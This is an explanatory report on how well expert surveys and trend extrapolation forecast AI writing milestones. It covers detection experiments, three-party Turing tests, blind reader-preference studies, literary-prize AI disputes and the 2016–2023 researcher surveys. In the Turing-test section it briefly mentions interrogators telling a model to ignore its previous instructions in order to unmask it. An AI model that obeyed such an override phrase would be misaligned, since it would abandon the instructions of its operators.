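# Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation of AI writing ability: how accurate each was

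## What was forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

Forecasts of AI writing ability predict when a machine will produce text of a given human standard, such as a school essay that earns high marks or a bestselling novel. Machine-learning researchers have given such dates in surveys since 2016. Other forecasters extended the measured improvement trends of text-generating systems to the level of a human writer. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so each method's accuracy can be checked.

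### How a language model writes

The AI systems in these forecasts are language models, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given the opening "The ferry left the", a model computes a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, perhaps 30% for "harbour", 20% for "dock" and almost nothing for "purple". During training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of existing text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss measures the model's average remaining error, and is lower when the model gives those tokens more probability.

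The program writes by running the same model in a loop. It picks one token, usually at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An 800-word essay takes about a thousand rounds. Many recent models also produce pages of working this way before they begin the answer the user sees.

A forecaster can therefore measure either prediction error, which a computer calculates to several decimal places, or the quality of the writing, which human readers have to judge and don't always agree on. A trend forecast can start from prediction error, while the experts in surveys predicted when AI would reach a given level of writing ability, so comparing the two kinds of forecast takes care.

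OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt for a few paragraphs of passable English before becoming incoherent. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and much the same design. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public simply ask for an essay. It was built on a later model of the same family, trained further on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-4 came in March 2023. By early 2026 RAND, a research institute, was publishing machine-drafted prose under its own name. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of its report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic launched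 Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

### A stated year and a fitted line

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted almost three years before GPT-2. The survey went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It covered 32 milestones, each put to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. The panel forecast 2026 for AI writing a high-school essay and 2049 for a bestselling book.

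Those years are median forecasts, and how Grace and colleagues calculated them matters for scoring. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The two framings are logically equivalent but drew different answers. Nobody knew which was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged over both. They fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2026 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the panel's median is 2026, although only one of the three gave it a 50% chance by then.

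The classic example of forecasting with a fitted line comes from chess, and Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. It passed the rating of Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year.

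Chess is very well suited to trend extrapolation. Players earn their ratings by winning and losing games, and humans and programs can play each other, so both can be rated on one scale, with the champion's rating as the target. Written text has no such scale. A forecaster has to use another quantity, such as prediction error or the computing power used for training, and then argue that some value of it corresponds to human writing. That argument is an additional forecast, and it can be wrong even if the trend continues exactly as predicted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the chess prediction an exception and judge most earlier attempts to forecast AI not very effective, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating.

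The two methods also overlap. A researcher answering a survey may well have a trend chart in mind, and someone extrapolating a trend has to use judgement to choose the indicator, the shape of the curve and the finishing level. The small expert panel that Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted found statistical methods more promising for AI, but also saw real benefit in adding judgement to them.

### Generalist forecasters

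A third group, generalist forecasters, belongs to neither camp. They answer questions on any subject and track how accurate they are. The best-known came out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011, with more than 200 questions on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, selected the top 2% of its volunteers each year and called them superforecasters. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the second year their averaged forecasts already beat the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth, and that their scores did not fall back towards the mean from one year to the next, as they would have if the scores had been due to luck alone.

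Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users give probabilities or dates for questions with written rules for settling them, and the site combines the answers. Anyone can register, so Metaculus users, unlike superforecasters, have not been selected for accurate past forecasts.

Superforecasters differ from domain experts in how they are selected. Surveys include machine-learning researchers because they have published in the field, without checking how accurate their past forecasts were. Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record and may know little about neural networks. It is uncertain how much this lack of knowledge reduces their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment team, said in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that well-read amateurs were not appreciably less accurate than specialists on political questions. On AI,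 the two groups can disagree widely even after long discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a forecast is made. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock estimated that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. He said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance at five years, and that those who do still fail to beat simple extrapolation. The date forecast in 2016 for school essays was ten years away.

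### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Tetlock's political experts were not well calibrated. By his account in the EA Global interview, events they called 85% likely happened roughly 65 or 70% of the time.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A perfect score is zero. The questions and outcomes below are invented.

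| Question, by a set date | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-written poem wins a local contest | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A machine-written play runs for a month | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| A newspaper prints a machine-written column | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.18** | | **0.30** |

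Both forecasters expected all three events, and both were wrong about the play. The cautious forecaster scored 0.18 and the bold one 0.30, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the bold forecaster did worse than that because they were so confident about the play.

The cautious forecaster's probabilities average 67%, and two of the three events happened, so the calibration is perfect on this tiny sample. But calibration is only part of skill. Someone who answered 67% to all three questions would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.22. The cautious forecaster does better because they gave the play a lower chance than the other two events, an ability that forecasting researchers call discrimination. Three questions are also too few to show that the bold forecaster was overconfident. Even if all three 95% forecasts were exactly right and the events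 were independent, at least one event would fail to happen 14% of the time.

A forecast given as a median year is hard to score from the median alone. If a panel gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, the Brier score for "by 2026" is 0.25 whether or not it arrives, so a scorer needs other points on the panel's curve, such as the chance it gave for arrival by 2020. With many milestones, a scorer can instead count how many arrived before their median years, which should be about half. But AI milestones tend to come early or late together. One advance in language models may bring forward essays, translation and summaries, so twenty early arrivals may reflect a single mistake about the pace of the field.

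### Why compare experts with trends

The case against experts comes largely from Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, published as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the simple rules.

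Tetlock has objected to people's frequent use of the earlier study as proof that experts are useless. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) explains that experts in that study had trouble beating extrapolation on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators, but that the study did not show them to be no better than chance. The article also scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters hurried, so the results only hint that the value of expertise varies by topic.

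Grace and colleagues knew of the 2005 result and asked why anyone should trust AI researchers to do better. Part of their answer was that although single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very steady over longer periods, as have some measures of AI performance, such as those in games and computer vision. Experts could use those trends in their forecasts. This is a fair point, but it supports trend extrapolation at least as much, because if the trends are that steady, they can be extended without an expert.

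They also argued that an average of many forecasts is often much more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's. The tournament evidence supports them, and Tetlock and colleagues credit better ways of combining forecasts with a further 35% gain over a plain average. However, averaging removes random error but not a misjudgement that the whole field shares, which is a risk here because machine-learning researchers read many of the same papers. In the EA Global interview, Tetlock gave the example of five advisers who each say 70%. If each relies on separate evidence, the right combined figure is higher, around 85%, but if all five have read the same file, there is no such reason to go above 70%.

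The political result applies less directly to AI, because "more of the same" can mean two things. In politics it mostly meant that the government stays in power or that growth continues at its recent rate. Applied to machine writing in 2016, it could mean that computers could not write a decent essay and would remain unable to. It could also mean that prediction error would keep falling, which suggests that computers would eventually write one. Applying Tetlock's rules never required choosing between a constant state and a constant rate of change, or converting an indicator, such as prediction error, into a described achievement, such as writing a decent essay. The political data therefore cannot show whether extrapolation beats experts on AI writing. Evidence from AI itself is thin, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

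### What decides a verdict

Whether a forecast was accurate depends first on what counts as success. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to assess for accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues use a clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "AI writes a good high-school essay" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know who marks the essay, which pupils it is compared with, and whether the best of fifty attempts counts. Vague wording also lets people excuse failed forecasts. Tetlock (2005), in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes supporters of the Iraq war who, when no weapons of mass destruction turned up, replied that the weapons would still be found or had gone to Syria. Similarly, a sceptic about AI could dismiss its essay as pastiche, and an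 enthusiast could say that the AI novel they forecast is only a year away.

The scorer also has to decide which forecasts to include. People make so many predictions that a few are bound to come true, as Gardner and Tetlock remark, and people remember those. The 1995 chess forecast is famous because it came true. A fair scorer chooses forecasts by date and source before looking at the results, and includes a survey's dull milestones as well as its striking ones.

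The ranking can also depend on how error is measured. If a panel in 2016 gave a median date of 2026 for a milestone that arrived in 2023, it was off by three years, or 30% of its ten-year horizon. That is a small error if the panel gave the milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2023, but a large one if it gave 5%, even though the median is the same in both cases. In 2026, a scorer can tell that a forecast of 2049 for an AI-written bestseller was too late if the book has already appeared, but can't tell that it was too early until 2049 has passed. Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived will therefore make any panel's forecasts seem more biased toward late dates than they were.

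## Deciding what counts as human-like text, and when it arrived

Whether a machine writes like a human depends on who reads the text and what they are asked to judge. By 2020, ordinary readers could barely tell short news articles by GPT-3 from ones written by people. Five years later, a few heavy chatbot users could still recognise almost every article by much newer models. A forecast that human-like text would arrive in 2020 could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on which result is used.

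Scoring the forecasts therefore takes several criteria, each with its own date. The easiest is that lay readers cannot tell a short machine-written passage from a human one, and a harder version uses practised readers as judges. Other criteria are that a machine passes for a person in conversation, that its school essay earns high marks, that readers prefer its text when they don't know who wrote it, and that a long work succeeds with publishers, prize juries or buyers. A text can meet one criterion and fail another. Readers may enjoy a story that an experienced reader would recognise at once as machine-written, and a teacher may give an essay a poor mark without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

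The safest date for each criterion is when someone first published good evidence that a model had met it. That date errs on the late side, because researchers often test models months or years after release.

### Short passages and lay readers

In a detection test, people read texts and say whether a human or a machine wrote each one. If half the texts come from a machine, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

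*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reports such a test on news articles of about 200 words. The researchers showed the model three earlier news articles as examples and had it write a new one. Participants could decline to give a definite answer, and the accuracy figures count only definite answers. Participants were right about 52% of the time on articles from the largest version of GPT-3, 76% on articles from a much smaller version, and about 86% on machine articles that the researchers had made bad on purpose. The two higher figures show that participants were paying attention and could spot weak machine text.

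Only two hundred words, though, give a model few chances to contradict itself or drift off topic, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, notes that people detect machine text better in longer passages.

Perhaps readers in 2020 didn't know what to look for. Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* by comparing how well untrained judges and judges with some training could identify texts by GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to *Language Model Behavior*, even people given special instructions and examples reached only about 55%, so a few minutes of coaching evidently does little. Longer practice may help more. Penn Engineering reports that a very large study by Chris Callison-Burch's team found that people can learn to spot machine text.

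Results since then mostly sit at chance or a little above it. According to the literature summary in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, people could detect the output of early systems but often do no better than guessing with newer ones, even when they feel certain. Some studies have found better accuracy. Researchers at Georgetown University showed 1,122 people short social media posts about the 2024 Trump–Harris debate, some real and some by six different models. Participants were right 58.6% of the time, as UA.News reported in *Uczestnicy badania rozpoznali wpisy AI tylko w 58,6% przypadków*. The true figure may be slightly different because the researchers could not rule out that some of the "human" posts also came from machines. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), where people read short justifications of moral and other choices, accuracy was consistently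 above chance but below 75%.

Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, tested complete short stories rather than passages. They took three stories from established literary journals and had ChatGPT write three on similar themes, each taking about five minutes to read. The Indian Express reports that the version was ChatGPT 4.0 and that the three experiments had 2,587 participants in total. In two of the experiments, a total of 905 people each read one human and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and said which was the human one. In the earlier one, 39.4% chose correctly, and in the other, some months later, 52% did.

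Readers who saw no difference between two stories would be right about half the time, so a score of 39.4% means that participants did see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This fits The Indian Express's account that participants who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. ChatGPT's stories passed for human, but a reader who knew that the usual guess tended to be wrong could have scored about 61% by reversing it. Participants who said they knew AI well did better, while those who said they knew fiction well did not.

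A weakness of the experiments is that thousands of readers judged only six stories, so the results are much better evidence of how Americans respond to those six than of machine fiction in general. Press coverage can also make it seem like there is more evidence than there is. The "new study" in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), broadcast on 2 December, is Sears and Weisberg's, not a further replication.

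### Readers who know what to look for

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were much better at detecting machine-written text. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and had language models write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Of the first five readers, four rarely or never used AI for writing. They labelled 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well.

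The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong about one of the 300 articles. The articles included some by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, which writes out its working before it answers. Neither paraphrasing nor a prompt designed to make the text sound human hid the machine-written articles. The experienced readers looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers often drew the wrong conclusion from rare words and correct grammar, but they were nearly as confident as the experienced group.

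This is strong evidence that practised readers could still tell AI text from human writing in early 2025, though it comes from very few people. The majority vote also hides some individual failures. One of the five caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of those written to sound human. A single experienced editor is therefore less reliable than the majority vote implies.

Practice with AI text seems to help people recognize it far more than knowledge of the subject does. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several small studies in which specialists did badly. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell machine-written research abstracts from real ones, and seven university instructors were close to chance when judging questions written for students. Knowing what a good abstract contains doesn't help a surgeon spot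 a machine-written one that contains the same things.

Newer models' writing still differs detectably from human writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test that used language models as detectors, with a simple prompt. On 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that were wholly AI-generated. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, could also name the company whose model produced a text, correctly in 98% of cases for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Machine prose in late 2026 must therefore still have regular features that an attentive reader could in principle learn, even if most readers miss them. Whether practised people still notice them is less certain, because the articles Russell and colleagues used came from models that are now about two years old.

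### Conversation

Conversation is harder to fake than a finished text, because the judge can ask questions. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine that both claim to be the human, then has to say which one is human.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of such tests. The earlier ones used a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4 with its best prompt was judged human in 49.7% of games, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54%. Interrogators judged real humans to be human in 66% and 67% of games, so GPT-4 was still well short of the human rate, and its scores near 50% don't amount to a pass.

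The three-party version removes this problem by making the interrogator choose between a human and a machine. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. In some games, they told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

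| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check whether the interrogators were guessing. If they had been, it would have won about half its games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real humans in both groups of participants, so March 2025 is a well-supported date for the arrival of human-like text in this format.

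The format is lenient, however. A typical game consisted of eight messages, and in 61% of games the interrogator made small talk. Interrogators who wrote something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, were right more often, but few tried either. An hour with a determined interrogator would be a much harder test. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona also doubled its success rate without any change to the model. Anyone who judged a model by its behaviour under a bare instruction would have dated this milestone later, so the date depends partly on how hard people tried to get the best out of the model.

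### School essays

The essay criterion matters a great deal for scoring the forecasts because the date the 2016 panel gave for it has now arrived. A simple, direct test would be to mix machine essays with pupils' work, have teachers mark them all under the usual scheme without knowing which were which, and count how many machine essays earned a top grade.

Detection studies don't measure writing quality, since a reader who can't tell two texts apart may think both are mediocre. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* comes closest. In that study, 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic theses and recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones.

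There is still an indirect case that human-like text had arrived by 2025. In that year's study, experienced lecturers could not reliably recognise the machine's academic prose. School essay marking also probably rewards structure, relevance and correct grammar more than originality, which suits a language model. However, the preference studies show that professionally trained readers can be severe on qualities that lay readers like in machine prose. The date could also be earlier. Penn Engineering notes that schools began to rethink their teaching soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though teachers' alarm does not show how they would have marked its essays. Human-like text probably arrived by 2025, but this evidence supports that conclusion only with low confidence.

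### Which text readers prefer

Whether readers prefer AI text is a separate test from whether they can detect it, and AI passed the preference test early in some kinds of writing. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared advertising and other persuasive copy by ChatGPT-4 with copy by human experts, and readers rated the ChatGPT-4 copy higher in quality.

The largest experiment on fiction is by Sears and Weisberg. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, with a label saying whether a human or an AI had written it. Some of the labels were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to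 Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated any story higher if they believed a human had written it.

Other studies have also found that readers rate text lower when they think a machine wrote it. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, but readers marked down any story they thought was machine-written, including those by people. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites earlier work on journalism and science communication, where readers found identical articles less meaningful, competent and trustworthy under a machine byline. One team tried to remove the effect by first giving participants articles about the impressive abilities of machines, and by giving the software a name and a gender, but neither worked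 reliably, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

A forecast that "readers will prefer AI fiction" can be scored as right in a blind test and wrong in a bookshop where the cover names the author. Blind tests are better for judging the writing, and open-market results for judging whether machine fiction will sell.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the most informative blind test of quality, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs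 without knowing who wrote them. The MFA readers came from the same group of writers, but none judged their own work.

With ordinary prompting, MFA readers preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, while general readers preferred the machine's. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the machine. The ratio was 0.13 among MFA readers and 1.82 among general readers. These ratios make the gaps look larger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's. MFA readers picked the machine's excerpt in roughly a quarter of pairs, and general readers picked it in a little under 60%.

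The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of individual authors, and repeated the comparison for 30 of them. The MFA readers now preferred the machine's excerpt for quality in 58% of pairs and for fidelity to the author's style in 74%. For general readers, the figures were 70% and 80%. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that put trained readers off and, it seems, much of what Pangram detects. It cost a median of only $81 per author.

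For MFA readers, October 2025 is a defensible date, but only for a specially trained model writing about a page of prose. Readers also compared its prose with that of skilled imitators of Han Kang, not with Han Kang's own. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that language models of the time could not sustain quality, theme and plot over thousands of words, although they expected that to change. The general readers' verdict also needs some caution, because under ordinary prompting they hardly agreed with each other about quality (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement), compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. They did prefer the machine on average, but their individual tastes varied widely.

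An informal test points the same way. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by established authors including himself and four by ChatGPT 5. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers liked ChatGPT's stories better on average. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that 964 readers took part and on average correctly identified only three of the eight stories as human or AI, one fewer than guessing would give. Lawrence ran a similar contest two years earlier and thought the humans were still ahead, according to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*. The change between the two contests is suggestive at best, because the readers were volunteers and there were only four stories on each side.

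Some experiments favour the human writers. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, written by ChatGPT and by 100 students, and gave each of 380 readers one of them. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less absorbed in the machine's. This is nearly the opposite of what Sears and Weisberg found, even though Appel and Malecki's study used weaker human writers and far more stories. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* suggests one reason why findings differ. Participants felt slightly less empathy for existing ChatGPT stories than for human ones, but they felt more for ChatGPT's when it wrote a new story in response to their own. The result of a test can therefore depend on whether it lets the machine tailor its text to each reader, an advantage no printed story has.

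### Novels, prizes and sales

The evidence is poorest for long works, because authors rarely admit that a machine wrote their book. The disclosed cases are modest. RAND's machine-drafted forecasting report is long, but RAND published it itself and its staff revised the drafts. Focus' *ИИ пишет романы, авторов подвергают нападкам, а издатели боятся скандалов* (2026), citing a Guardian feature, reports that the South African novelist Coral Hart says AI has helped her write more than 370 titles under 21 pen names and earn a six-figure income. By her own account, that is a kind of commercial success, but she also says that she wouldn't rely on the machine entirely for craft or composition, and an income spread over hundreds of titles doesn't require any one of them to do well.

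Three publishing disputes in 2026 concerned suspected AI writing. Readers online accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detector also classified their stories as AI-written, but Digital Trends reports that a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers of the British edition complained of machine-like prose, including 159 uses of "sharp" or "sharply" in 247 pages. Ballard blames an acquaintance who edited the book. Fourteen publishers bid for a crime novel by Jerry Falade, who signed for more than $2 million before his agents withdrew their support over AI concerns. He says he used AI for research and not for the writing. The Week's *When bots write books* covers the Ballard and Falade cases.

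The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing as AI-generated. Its author, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, denies using AI. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the organisers spent a month conducting interviews and checking drafts and timestamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. NPR also notes that every author accused in that year's prize disputes was nonwhite, which has led people to ask about bias.

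Critics of the decision have more than suspicion to support them. Pangram had rated all 25 earlier Caine winners as fully human, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature*, a commentary published before the inquiry ended, reports that an earlier story by Kundizeza got the same rating. If the detector misread African literary English, it should have misread some of those stories too.

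But 25 clean results cannot establish a very low error rate. Pangram claims one false alarm in 10,000 texts, but independent tests have been less consistent. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no false alarms, while Russell and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 2% of human articles. With a 2% error rate, there would still be about a 60% chance that it flagged none of the 25 winners. Most of the winners also wrote before chatbots were common, whereas a writer in 2026 may have picked up habits from machine prose, which is now widespread. Other detectors can be very unstable. According to The Week, one program rated an aspiring novelist's manuscript as certainly AI, then as wholly human after he deleted a few sentences.

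These disputes therefore can't show when human-like text arrived. Even if every accusation were true, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the text a person had selected or rewritten, and the two prizes went to short stories. Falade's novel would be the strongest evidence of these cases, since 14 publishers wanted it, but only if a machine wrote the text, which he denies.

Sales evidence so far leans in favor of human-written books. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others. Some AI-generated books could still be hits even if they sell less on average. However, The Week says that human authors still dominate the book charts, and its review of the year's disputes names no largely AI-written novel that reached the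 New York Times bestseller list. This doesn't prove there has been none, because an author who had used AI to write most of a bestseller would have good reason to keep quiet.

A bestseller list is also an odd measure of writing ability, because many books sell through fame and marketing. A machine could write well enough for the list and never appear on it, or it could appear there with a mediocre book published under a celebrity's name.

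### Dates of arrival

| Criterion | Earliest defensible date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers cannot tell a passage of about 200 words from a human one | May 2020, with GPT-3 | High |
| Lay readers cannot pick out the human-written one of two short stories | 2026, with an older ChatGPT model | Moderate: six stories |
| Practised readers cannot tell an article from a human one | Not reached in January 2025 | Moderate: five readers, models of 2024 |
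| A machine passes for human in a five-minute, three-party conversation | March 2025, with GPT-4.5 and a persona | High for this format, low for longer or expert questioning |
| A school essay earns high marks | Probably by 2025 | Low: inferred without blind marking |
| General readers prefer the machine's text in a blind test | 2023 for advertising copy, October 2025 for literary excerpts | Moderate |
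| Readers with MFA training prefer it in a blind test | October 2025, with models fine-tuned on one author | Moderate for 450 words, none for longer work |
| A largely machine-written novel succeeds with a publisher or jury | No undisputed case by early December 2026 | Moderate: authors have reason to hide AI use |
| A largely machine-written novel reaches the New York Times list | Not established | Low |

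## Scoring the expert surveys

Machine-learning researchers answered large surveys about future AI abilities in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Two people have graded the 2016 answers and found them fairly accurate. One of them also graded the 2022 answers, given by a similar group to the same questions, and found them badly wrong. Neither grader focused mainly on writing. On the writing tasks alone, the 2016 respondents mostly expected AI to take several years longer than it did.

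### Who answered, and what they had to date

All four surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, above all NeurIPS and ICML.

| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| September–October 2019 | Authors at the same two in 2018 | 524, of which 296 had usable forecasts | 20% |
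| June–August 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

Katja Grace led the 2016 survey and two later ones, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports together. Another team ran the 2019 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes it. A further survey went out in December 2024 and was published in September 2026, so there has been little time for its forecast dates to pass.

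The total respondent counts overstate the evidence on writing, because each respondent estimated dates for only a few tasks. In 2016, 42 people gave a date for the school essay and 27 for the bestseller. By 2023, each task had about 250 answers.

The essay task was to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". One sample question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. In 2016, the plagiarism condition referred to copying, not to AI-generated text. For fiction, the standard was a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York Times ...". Respondents were therefore forecasting the quality of a machine's writing rather than its sales.

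Three more tasks involved answering questions in plain language. Two covered facts that anyone can look up, one with short answers (how many species of lizard live in Great Britain) and the other with open-ended answers (why the lights dim when the microwave is on). For both, the machine had to do better than an expert on the subject with internet access. The third covered questions with no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition, and required only good answers.

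In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This makes an early forecast very hard to refute, because if no machine has done the task by the stated year, a defender of the forecast can reply that a lab could have done it but never tried.

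Zhang and colleagues removed that excuse in 2019 by asking when each task would be "achieved and made public". They also made the writing tasks harder. The essay now had to be ten pages long and written for a college history class, and the novel had to reach the bestseller list, not just be good enough for it.

### Why one survey has several dates

Published accounts give the 2016 panel's date for the essay as 2023 or 2026, and its date for the bestseller as 2046, 2049 or 2059. All five dates come from the same set of answers.

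The survey asked some respondents in how many years each task would reach set probabilities, and asked the rest for the probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore (2023), one of the two gradings, used only the first group's answers. Their median answers for a 50% chance were 7 years for the essay and 30 for the bestseller, which gives 2023 and 2046. If the two wordings went to equal numbers of people, the 2023 date for the essay comes from about 21 respondents.

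Grace and colleagues averaged the curves fitted to everyone's answers, which gave 9.6 and 33 years, or 2026 and 2049. Their dates are later partly because people who give probabilities for fixed years tend to be more cautious. Levermore reports that people who named years put the 50% point for a song good enough for the US Top 40 ten years away. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at only 27.5%.

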